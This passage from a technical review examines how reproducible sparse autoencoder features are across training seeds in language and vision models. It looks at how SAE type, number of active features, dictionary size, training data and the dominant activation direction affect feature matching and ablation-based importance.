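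This ranking reverses the one from Song and colleagues' synthetic test. Gerasimov and colleagues don't discuss the reversal, so any explanation is a guess. The synthetic samples each had exactly three active concepts, and the TopK SAE had $k = 3$, so it had no spare activations to split a concept into parts. In GPT-2, nobody knows how many concepts are active, and a budget of 64 may well leave spare activations on many tokens. BatchTopK can move spare activations between tokens but can't remove them. The negative strengths in the synthetic data also put ReLU+L1 at a disadvantage it may not have on real activations.

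The synthetic test also measured recovery of the true concepts, while the GPT-2 table reports only agreement between seeds. Training both types on synthetic data with positive strengths and a $k$ that is too large would help distinguish these explanations.

### The number of active features

Allowing more active features makes TopK dictionaries less reproducible. On GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 more than doubled the unstable fraction, while explained variance rose by only 0.04. Paulo and Belrose also found that two seeds shared fewer features as $k$ increased on Pythia 160M. JumpReLU is less sensitive, and its stable fraction stayed between 60% and 62% as the number of active features rose from 29 to 93.

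Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried much larger values of $k$. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, using 1 billion tokens and three seeds for each value of $k$. They call a feature stable if its nearest match in each of the other two seeds' dictionaries has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

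| $k$ | Never-active features | Stable, all features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.2% | 64% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 56% |
| 256 | 69% | 3.4% |

Their definition is looser than that of Gerasimov and colleagues, because a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.8 has a 64% chance of matching in both other runs. So the 64% in this table doesn't mean that features recur more often in Pythia 70M than in GPT-2.

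At $k = 256$, most features are dead. Lim and colleagues checked whether this alone explains the collapse. Counting only features active at least 100 times in a test set of 1.31 million tokens raised the stable share to about 16%, still far below the shares at 64 and 128. They also replaced the 0.7 cutoff with one based on how similar unrelated features are at each $k$. That raised the share of matched features at $k = 256$ from between 1% and 4% to between 13% and 15%, compared with 66% to 84% for smaller values of $k$.

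These checks may not remove the whole effect of dead features. Only about a fifth of the features at $k = 256$ are in regular use, so a concept that has a feature in one run may have none in the next because the feature that would have captured it died. Excluding dead features from the count doesn't restore the matches they could have provided. Part of the collapse may therefore come from SAEs that trained badly rather than directly from the larger $k$.

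There is also a geometric reason why very different dictionaries could reconstruct Pythia 70M's activations about equally well when an SAE has 256 active features per token. The activations have 512 dimensions, so the SAE uses half as many directions as there are dimensions for each token. The spark condition requires any $2k$ directions to be independent, where $k$ is the number of active features. Here $2k$ is 512, the largest number of independent directions possible in that space.

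A researcher who wants features to recur could simply lower $k$, at the risk of mixing correlated concepts, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulations.

### What a larger dictionary adds

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged a dictionary, its single base64 feature became three. Researchers call this feature splitting. If larger dictionaries only split features, a small dictionary would cover the same content as a large one, in less detail.

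Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, mainly on layer 8 of GPT-2. They took one feature from a larger SAE, added its contribution to the output of a smaller one, and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature supplies something the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that content, and the sum counts it twice.

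Leask and colleagues added each feature of a 1,536-feature SAE to an SAE with 768 features. Features whose highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce reconstruction error, while those above 0.7 tended to increase it. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some features, as well as being coarser.

Gerasimov and colleagues take their cutoff of 0.7 from this work. But that cutoff is specific to GPT-2, and Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Two Gemma features with a cosine of 0.5 would count as overlapping at 0.4 but as unmatched at 0.7. Some of the Gemma features that seem to disappear under a new seed may therefore have a partial counterpart with a cosine below the usual 0.7.

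Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two active features. A larger SAE could use nine features, one for each combination, and represent it with only one. Training for sparsity favours the nine features, although they contain no new information. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square".

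Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Someone who compared a small dictionary from an early checkpoint with a large one from a later checkpoint could easily conclude that the model had learned about blue squares, when only the dictionary had grown. Using the same dictionary size for both SAEs prevents this mistake. Even then, two seeds might give different combinations their own features if the dictionary doesn't have room for all of them.

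Sparsity also encourages absorption. In the earlier example, suppose the concepts "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions, and both have strength 1 on the word "lion". Representing them with two separate features takes two activations that sum to 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions needs one activation of 1.41, which reduces the L1 penalty and uses one of the active features TopK allows instead of two. The general "starts with L" feature then stays inactive on "lion".

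Absorption can affect matching too. The combined "lion" feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the one that an SAE without absorption would have learned, which barely counts as a match. If it absorbed a third perpendicular direction of equal strength, perhaps for animals, the cosine would drop to 0.58 and the two features would no longer match. SAEs trained from different seeds could therefore learn features for the same word that don't match, because each absorbed different directions.

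Training length is not the only reason Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of disagreement between seeds. Allowing fewer active features also increases absorption, yet it increased agreement between their seeds. Only enlarging the dictionary fitted the absorption explanation, because it increases absorption and reduced agreement.

Other results make even the effect of dictionary size less clear. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features on three layers of each of three models, and the direction of the change depended on the layer. These four cases show the range, with the unstable fraction first and the stable fraction second:

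| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 16.1% / 35.6% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 3.5% / 47.0% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 9.6% / 56.9% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 0.8% / 62.9% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

A larger dictionary usually has a smaller share of stable features, those that recur under nearly every seed. This share fell in seven of the nine cases between the smallest and largest dictionary size. The share of unstable features, which almost never recur, rose in five cases and fell in four.

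Part of this may be due to too little training. With 64 active features per token, the average feature is active on 0.39% of tokens in a dictionary of 16,384 features and on 0.10% in one of 65,536. Over 1 billion tokens, that is 3.9 million activations per feature in the smaller dictionary and 1 million in the larger one. The jump to 46.8% on Pythia looks like a training problem, perhaps that many features were hardly ever active, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't investigate it.

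Liu varied the dictionary size on layer 21 of Pythia 410M from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations. Dictionaries above a certain ratio seemed less reproducible at first, but with enough training, dictionaries of every size reached a mean maximum cosine of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level. However, the mean could stay the same while the number of features that never recur changes. Paulo and Belrose trained for 8 billion tokens and still saw overlap decline with dictionary size, so larger dictionaries may need very long training to become as reproducible as smaller ones, if they ever do.

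### Training for longer

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, keeping their main TopK settings on GPT-2. The unstable fraction fell early in training and then levelled off, dropping only from about 10% at 1 billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. The stable fraction kept rising, but at a slowing rate. More training therefore helps mostly with features that already recur in some runs, while a small group seems to depend on the seed however long training lasts.

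The early improvement can be large. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with $k = 64$, the share of features with a match in both other runs rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion, excluding features with a match in only one.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when this process has finished. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Their reconstruction loss stopped improving by about epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the similarity between different seeds' dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same gap and gives the same figure as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation*, so the two probably report the same experiments and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

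A plausible reason for the gap is that once the features jointly cover a region of activation space, rotating them within it barely changes the loss, so gradient descent only weakly constrains their final directions.

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE until its loss flattens and another for ten times as long. Both may reconstruct activations well, but many of the first SAE's features could still change with more training. Comparing the two would then show lost and gained features even if both were trained on the same model checkpoint.

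### Less data and different data

Ghosh and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs, using Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B. They trained SAEs on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of each model's activations, sampled as the model processed new text, and compared them with an SAE trained on all 500 million activations. The table gives the share of Gemma features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule.

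| SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU+L1 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

By other measures, the SAEs converged much sooner. Reconstructions from SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as those from the SAE trained on 500 million. The best single feature for detecting a labelled concept was about as accurate whatever the amount of training data. Absorption didn't fall steadily with more data, and was often lower in the SAEs trained on less. An SAE can therefore do well on most standard tests while its individual features are still far from those that more data would produce.

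The 29% figure compares a small-budget SAE with a large-budget one, so it isn't the overlap that two SAEs trained on 50 million tokens would have. A second 500-million-token SAE with a different seed would show how high the figure could reasonably go. Paulo and Belrose found an overlap of only 30% between two fully trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B under the same rule, so 29% might not be much worse than a change of seed alone would give. But two fully trained SAEs on Gemma could overlap more than two on Llama.

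It is also unclear whether the small-budget SAEs had less data or simply less training. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation once, but both cannot be true across different data budgets. With their batch size of 2,048, using each activation once gives about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million. Either the small-budget SAEs saw the same activations many times, or they stopped before the sparsity setting reached full strength, which takes 5,000 steps. In the second case, the 2.2% reflects unfinished training.

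The comparison between the two SAE types is also imperfect because they differed in sparsity. The BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160 active features per token, while some of the study's ReLU+L1 SAEs with 16,384 features had around 1,000 or more. The higher figures for ReLU+L1 are consistent with the results on GPT-2, but the difference in sparsity may partly explain them.

The choice of training activations also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which favours unusual activations by repeatedly picking the one farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, the activation vectors it chose were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream, while random selection left the average unchanged. SAEs trained on the random selection reconstructed better, but those trained on the unusual activations had better automatic descriptions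 in 79% of comparisons. Each comparison used the same model and amount of data, so the selection alone changed what the SAEs learned. However, these scores describe whole dictionaries and don't measure how many features the SAEs trained on the two selections share.

Changing the corpus would probably have a larger effect. Cho and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, argue that outside text may partly differ from the model's training data, and they trained SAEs on text generated by the model instead. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Cho and colleagues report that this improved agreement between seeds. That helps in choosing a corpus, but to support a claim that a concept changed, we also need to know how many features are shared by two SAEs trained on different text.

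Results from different studies can't supply that number. Paulo and Belrose, for example, trained their SAEs on the Pile for Pythia, OpenWebText for GPT-2 and RedPajama for Llama, so the text changed whenever the model did. A more direct test would be to train SAEs on one model with the same starting weights and settings, some on news and some on computer code, and count the matching features. The hedging example suggests there would be fewer matches, because the feature's direction in that example depended on how often two concepts occurred together.

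### The order of the data

The main seed studies held data order fixed, as did Lim and colleagues, so they provide almost no evidence about its effect. Gerasimov and colleagues drew each batch at random from a store of about 262,000 activations, but made the same draws in every run.

Lim and colleagues expect dictionaries to be easier to match when their training data comes in the same order, but note that they haven't tested whether stability holds when the order differs. Order could plausibly matter because the first batches could influence which features come to represent which concepts. If one run begins with many financial tables and another with many recipes, their features might develop differently even with the same starting weights.

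The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained probably started from the same weights, as the shared feature indices suggest, yet most BatchTopK features failed the strict rule at 50 million tokens. Identical starting weights apparently don't determine the dictionary when the data change. But both the amount and the order of the data changed, so the experiment can't show how much the order matters.

A researcher could easily isolate the effect of data order by training several SAEs from the same starting weights on differently shuffled copies of the same data, and then several more with both the weights and the order changed. If a new order lowered a feature's probability of reappearing from 0.99 to 0.9, the probability of its being absent by chance would rise from 0.01 to 0.1, making its absence ten times weaker as evidence that the concept had changed.

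Researchers who train their own SAEs on two checkpoints can largely avoid this uncertainty by using the same text, data order and settings for both, and by measuring how often features reappear under those conditions. For two SAEs downloaded from different groups, a reappearance probability measured with a shared data order is probably too high, and using it would overstate the evidence that a missing feature gives for a lost concept.

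## Whether matched features do the same work when removed

Overlap counts every feature equally, whether or not the model depends on what the feature captures. If the features that don't recur had little effect on the model's output, a researcher comparing checkpoints could ignore them and track the important ones. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means removing a feature's contribution from the activations and running the rest of the model on what remains.

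### Removing unstable features in bulk

Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of features from the dictionaries in their 96-run GPT-2 experiment. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. They then measured how much variance the remaining reconstruction explained, and the model's next-token loss when that reconstruction replaced the real activations.

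Removing the unstable features lowered explained variance only slightly and modestly harmed the model's predictions. Removing a quarter as many stable features did substantially more damage on both measures. Activation frequency can't explain the gap, because although stable features are active about two and a half times as often, the unstable groups were four times as large and so accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations. Some stable features have much larger activations, which may explain part of the gap.

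The groups were random, so this result describes unstable features in bulk. A few of them could still matter a great deal.

### The most important features recur least

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on the middle layers of ten language models. They removed each SAE's features one at a time and ranked them by how much the model's prediction loss rose. They then checked which of the top 50 had a match in another seed's dictionary, using the nearest match and a cutoff of 0.7.

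In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match. Fifty random features from the same dictionaries would include 19 to 27 without a match.

In all five models, most of the variance in the activations lies along one direction, the first principal component. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values that language models often produce in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. The table shows three of the five models and two others for comparison.

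| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Overlap, all features | Overlap, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 47% | 5.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 63% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 66% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 58% | 87% |

The problem is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, where the direction is less dominant, the most important features recur more often than the rest.

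By default, the seed in these runs set both the starting weights and the order of the training data, whereas most seed studies hold the order fixed. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs with the same order for every seed, the overlap was 45.8%, compared with 46.6% when the order varied too. The two figures come from slightly different selections of features and pairs of seeds, but varying the order as well as the starting weights doesn't seem to lower overlap much, at least in this setup.

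### Two tilted features

Delisle and Tan explain the failure with a small construction. Let $v$ be the dominant direction, and suppose a token's activation vector is $a v$, with $a$ positive. One feature that points along $v$ can reconstruct it with an activation of $a$. So can two features tilted away from $v$ by the same angle $\theta$, on opposite sides:

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

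Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If both features have activation $a / (2\cos\theta)$, their components along $u$ cancel and they add up to $a v$. A TopK SAE with $k$ of at least 2 therefore has zero error with either solution, for every $\theta$ below 90 degrees and every choice of $u$.

Another seed could use a perpendicular direction $u'$ instead of $u$. Each feature in one pair would have a cosine similarity of $\cos^2\theta$ with each feature in the other. When $\theta$ is 80 degrees, this similarity is 0.03, so the two dictionaries would reconstruct the same direction perfectly without sharing a feature.

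Now remove $d_+$. Half of $a v$ remains, along with the sideways part of $d_-$, which nothing cancels any more. The squared error is

$$\frac{a^2}{4} + \frac{a^2 \tan^2\theta}{4} = \frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta}$$

At 80 degrees, removing one feature gives an error of $8.3a^2$, and 97% of it is in the sideways direction, which was absent from the original activation. Removing both features gives an error of only $a^2$, about an eighth as large, because their sideways parts cancel.

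Real SAEs spread the dominant direction over 38 to 106 such features per model, about 1% of the features that are ever active. Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles have a match in another run. On GPT-2's massive-activation tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features are partly aligned with the dominant direction, which leaves almost none for anything else the token represents. Five of the ten dictionaries also contain one or two features that point nearly straight along the dominant direction, and those recur in every run.

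To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature perpendicular to the dominant direction, so the reconstruction of that direction stayed intact. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much harm as removing the whole feature.

Removing features together gives more mixed results. In GPT-2, removing 455 features with unusually high alignment together raised the loss by 2.4, while the increases from removing just the top 50 one at a time add up to 4.8. That fits the idea that removing features one at a time does harm mainly by breaking a cancellation. In Qwen, however, removing 141 such features together raised the loss by 7.7, more than the 5.5 total from removing its top 50 one at a time. Most of that harm came from losing the dominant direction itself, which the model depends on.

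A feature can therefore have a high ablation score because the SAE's reconstruction depends on it to balance other features, whether or not the model uses a concept the feature captures.

### Why the two results can both hold

The failure is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, the overlap is 5.5% for the top 50 features, 46% for the top 150 and 60% for the top 300, compared with 47% for the whole dictionary. Over all features, importance and recurrence correlate weakly but positively in every model, between 0.11 and 0.19. That agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that a typical unstable feature matters less than a typical stable one.

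Random sampling may not fully explain why Gerasimov and colleagues saw so little damage, though. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found about 65 tiles whether they halved or doubled the dictionary. If the dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues had as many, a random 400 of their roughly 1,600 unstable features would include about 16. Removing any one of the top 50 features in GPT-2 raises the loss by about 0.1, so removing 16 tiles could well do visible damage.

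A more likely reason is that the dominant direction was weaker or missing in their data. Their SAEs explain 89% of the variance at layer 7. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explain 99.6% at layer 6, but only 86% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Rescaling the activations or leaving out the first token could cause this difference. If something like that happened, the masking experiment gives little information about SAEs trained with the dominant direction intact in the activations.

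The gap between 99.6% and 86% is itself a problem for comparing SAEs. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained overall} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{unexplained outside the dominant direction}$$

In Qwen, $1 - w$ is about 0.0011, so the SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance overall even though they miss 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

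The same arithmetic could mislead someone comparing checkpoints. Suppose the dominant direction grew from 90% to 99% of the variance between two checkpoints, and each checkpoint's SAE captured that direction fully but missed 20% of the remaining variance. Explained variance would rise from 98% to 99.8%, although the second SAE captured the remaining variance no better than the first.

### Repairing the ranking

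If tiles cause the failure, an L1 penalty should reduce it, because the penalty favours the dictionary with the smaller total activation. At 80 degrees, the tilted pair needs a total activation of $5.8a$, while a single feature along $v$ needs $a$.

When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2, top-50 overlap rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Overlap across the whole dictionary rose from 46% to 57%. ReLU+L1 SAEs, which have an L1 penalty by design, had a top-50 overlap of at least 95% in all eight models where they were compared with other types.

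The penalty seems to make the sideways parts more consistent between seeds instead of eliminating them, which doesn't quite fit the simple picture of one aligned feature replacing the tiles. With the penalty, the number of partly aligned features in GPT-2 grew from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. But 72% of them now had a match, compared with 3% before.

The penalty's strength also has to be chosen carefully. In a separate ten-seed experiment, the same nominal strength left an average of 0.05 features active per token, and the SAEs reconstructed essentially nothing outside the dominant direction.

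For the other main fix, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the output. In the models where the problem occurs, this raised top-50 overlap from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside the dominant direction also improved, by 34% in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models.

Some changes to the ranking help without any retraining, as the GPT-2 results show:

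| Change | New SAE needed | Top-50 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 5.5% |
| Small L1 penalty | yes | 94.9% |
| Dominant direction removed before training | yes | 73.0% |
| Partly aligned features left out of the ranking | no | 77.5% |
| First token left out when measuring loss | no | 70.0% |
| Active values swapped for the feature's other active values instead of zero | no | 83.0% |

(The rows come from several sets of runs, whose overlap without any change was 5.5% or 6.4%.)

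In GPT-2, leaving out the first token position raises the overlap from 5.5% to 70%, so much of the apparent importance came from damage at the start of each text. This won't work in every model, because in Qwen the dominant direction still holds 99.7% of the variance without the first token. Swapping values instead of zeroing them also helped much less in Pythia 1.4B, where the overlap was only 27.5%.

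Removing the dominant direction changes which features reach the top of the ranking, but it doesn't make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible. Overall overlap stays between 44% and 68%, and in GPT-2 it falls slightly.

That matters a lot to someone who follows only the most important features from one checkpoint to the next. In Pythia 1.4B, a top-50 feature has a 6% chance of a match under a new seed. If someone starts with a 10% probability that a concept was lost, failing to find a match for its feature would raise that probability to less than 11%. When the dominant direction is removed before training, the chance of a match is 92%, and a missing match would raise the probability from 10% to about 58%.

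### Moving an edit between dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also tested whether features ranked highly by their corrected method control something specific. They chose five features from the top 50 and replaced those features' activations on one sentence with the values from a copy in which the subject was changed from singular to plural, or the reverse. They counted an edit as successful if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are", but using values from a copy in which only another noun had changed did not.

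Features from the original top 50 had a success rate of zero in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen. After the researchers left partly aligned features out of the ranking, the rate rose to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, it was about 65% with either ranking.

They then replaced each chosen feature with its match from another seed's dictionary and repeated the edits. In GPT-2, success with the corrected ranking fell from 9.1% to between 8.6% and 8.9%, depending on how they searched for the match, so for these features the matches worked nearly as often as the originals. But the test only counts whether the verb flips, and two edits that both flip it could differ a lot in what else they change.

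### Comparing two removals directly

Li compares the whole effect of each removal in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch and refine these vectors layer by layer. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU+L1 SAEs with different seeds, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and paired every sampled feature with its one-to-one match in each of the other four SAEs. This gives 2,560 pairs per setting.

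For each pair, Li removed the feature, separately removed its match, and recorded how each removal changed the encoder's final output on 500 images. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so the two changes can differ by at most half the size of the first. For example, a match would barely pass if removing it had the same effect at half the strength.

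| Setting | Active features per token | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 76 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

The passes are very unlikely to be due to chance. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random, untrained decoder directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. The counts also barely changed on 500 new images.

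The middle column counts pairs whose decoder and encoder cosines both exceed 0.7, much like the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. It includes every pair that passed the removal test, but 41% of the pairs it counts failed at DINOv2 layer 6, 21% at SigLIP layer 11, and 11% in the half-size dictionaries at DINOv2 layer 11. Overlap at a cutoff of 0.7 therefore overstates how many features have the same effect when removed, by amounts that vary across settings.

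It isn't clear why DINOv2 layer 6 does so much worse, because the study changes two things at once. The layer 6 SAEs have by far the most active features, and a removal there passes through six later layers instead of one.

Even fewer features pass if the effect must hold under every seed. Only 50 of the 640 sampled features at DINOv2 layer 6 passed with their matches in all four other SAEs, compared with 211 at SigLIP layer 11 and 368 in the half-size dictionaries.

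### Why a cosine of 0.7 is not enough

The formula given earlier for how far a match's contribution is from the feature's own, which Li calls the layer error, explains most of these failures. On each token, the feature adds $z d$ and its match adds $z' d'$, where $d$ and $d'$ have length 1. Expanding the squared difference and summing over tokens gives

$$\sum \lVert z d - z' d' \rVert^2 = \sum z^2 + \sum z'^2 - 2\,(d \cdot d') \sum z z'$$

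Dividing by $\sum z^2$ turns this into

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation cosine, and $r$ the relative size of the match's activations.

At a decoder cosine of 0.7, the minimum error is 0.51, about twice the pass mark of 0.25. If the two features always activate equally strongly, the error is $1 + 1 - 1.4 = 0.60$.

A pair with $c$ and $\rho$ both at 0.9 looks very close but still fails, because its layer error is at least $1 - 0.81^2 = 0.34$. Both have to reach about 0.93 before the pair can pass.

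These limits apply at the layer where the removal happens, and later layers could shrink or enlarge the difference. Later layers rarely changed whether a pair passed, however. Predicting a pass whenever the layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The exceptions included several pairs at DINOv2 layer 6 that passed at the output despite layer errors between 0.26 and 0.33. In the half-size dictionaries, one pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and it failed again on a third set of images. Li added the layer rule after seeing the first results, but it also predicted better than a rule based only on cosines when tested on new images and on a second sample of features.

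Li fitted the cosine rule's thresholds to the outcomes in a separate development setting, where the best decoder cutoff was 0.96, far above the usual 0.7. The pass mark of 0.25 is a choice, but doubling it to 0.5 raised the pass rate at DINOv2 layer 6 only from 12% to 16%, so the low rate there doesn't depend much on the exact mark.

The percentages could differ for language models or TopK SAEs. But the algebra at the layer is the same for any SAE, so a match at 0.7 in GPT-2 isn't enough to show that two features make interchangeable contributions.

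A researcher can also misread a comparison of checkpoints when removing a feature and its match at the later checkpoint has different effects. That difference alone doesn't show that the model now uses the concept differently. In Li's three settings, 30% to 88% of matched pairs had different effects when only the SAE's seed had changed, so the researcher first needs to measure how often this happens with their own SAEs. The later layers also differ between checkpoints, so removing exactly the same contribution could have a different effect even if the layer under study had not changed.

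### Which seeds *PhysSAE* varied

It would help if different dictionaries at least shared some functional property, and *PhysSAE* appears to report such a case. It studies networks trained to solve six equations, with three training seeds for the network and three SAE seeds for each trained network. Between SAE seeds, only 1% to 2% of matched pairs have a cosine above 0.7. The average cosine of about 0.35 is not far above chance, since 512 random directions in these 128-unit layers would average about 0.26 with their nearest match.

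The functional measure in *PhysSAE* is the smallest fraction of a network's input domain, which covers position and time, that contains 80% of the change caused by removing a feature. A smaller fraction means a more localized effect. The average was between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the equation, for SAE features chosen because they track a physical quantity, and between 0.41 and 0.75 for principal components. *PhysSAE* describes this localization as stable even though the features are not, and concludes that it is a property of the network's representation and not of any particular SAE.

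The features in that comparison fail to recur across SAE seeds, but the claim of stable localization concerns network seeds. The published procedure removes features from only the first of each network's three SAEs, so it does not test whether localization survives a change of SAE seed. The evidence is uncertain even across network seeds. The paper's text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which may also include variation between physical quantities.

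The measure also has little to do with feature directions. These networks compute their output as a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so removing feature $k$ changes the output at position $x$ and time $t$ by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,\big(W_{\text{out}}\, d_k\big)$$

For a network with one output, the factor in brackets is a single number for each feature, so it scales the feature's effect equally everywhere. Localization therefore depends only on where the feature is active, and two features could have the same score while affecting opposite ends of the domain.

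Nine SAEs already exist for each equation. To test directly whether different SAEs contain features that have the same effect when removed, one could remove the feature that best tracks a given quantity from each of the three SAEs trained on one network, then compare the resulting changes point by point.

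## Methods that make features recur, and ways to predict which will

When features recur more reliably across runs, a missing feature is stronger evidence that the model changed. Several training methods are designed to increase agreement between runs. Removing the dominant direction before training helps the most important features recur, but it doesn't improve agreement across the dictionary as a whole. Besides agreeing across runs, a dictionary should reproduce the activations well enough for the model to work as before (fidelity), and each feature should capture one concept that the model represents (correctness).

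SAEs can have one of these properties without the others. Two SAEs that start from the same weights and barely train agree almost perfectly, but they reconstruct badly and their features capture nothing. An SAE that covers the percent sign with two perpendicular features, one on each side of the true direction, can reproduce the activations exactly even though neither feature is correct. A dictionary of ten true features would be correct but would leave out nearly everything else. SAEs trained from different seeds can all learn the same wrong feature, as in the hedging example.

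### Penalizing the weights

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the SAE's own weights to the loss. For a TopK SAE, the loss becomes

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2\big)$$

Since every decoder direction has length 1, the decoder term is constant and the penalty only shrinks encoder rows. If a feature improves reconstruction too little to offset the penalty, its encoder row shrinks to zero and the feature dies.

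On layer 3 of Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that pass the strict matching rule from under 2% to about 35%. But with $k = 40$ it left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive, so the number of shared features roughly doubled, from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary, but they haven't tested this.

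The baseline is also weak, since fewer than 10% of features had a decoder match above 0.7 without the penalty. The penalty might add much less to SAEs like those of Lim and colleagues on the same layer, where 64% of features had a match in both other seeds.

On MNIST, the share of all features that pass the strict rule rose from 1.7% to 12.5%, but the share with a nearest decoder match above 0.7 fell from 48% to 43%.

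Jedryszek and Crook give no reconstruction error for the Pythia SAEs. SAEs with the penalty were often among the best on a set of benchmarks that includes how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. However, their features were less interpretable. Of 300 features sampled with the penalty, 115 got no valid description, while all 300 sampled without it got one.

With the penalty, the features that did get a description were better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Steering moved the text towards the described concept in 13.0% of attempts, compared with 6.3% without the penalty.

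### Building features from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where decoder directions can point. They first sort a vision model's activations into 32,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method, and take the average of each cluster. These averages form the rows of a fixed matrix $C$. With decoder directions as the rows of $D$, an archetypal SAE learns

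$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each feature is a weighted average of the cluster averages, plus a small correction from $\Lambda$ whose length is capped. The weights for each feature are a row of $W$, and they are nonnegative and sum to 1. This construction is meant to keep features from pointing in directions unrelated to the data.

In published results on DINOv2, archetypal SAEs learned much more similar features across runs than TopK SAEs did, with almost no loss in explained variance. The average one-to-one cosine between runs was 0.93 for archetypal SAEs and 0.54 for TopK SAEs, while explained variance was 89.3% and 89.5%, respectively.

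Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this agreement comes from the starting weights. $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so each feature begins exactly at one cluster average. Every run uses the same averages, so the decoders are identical before training begins. Only the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data differ between runs.

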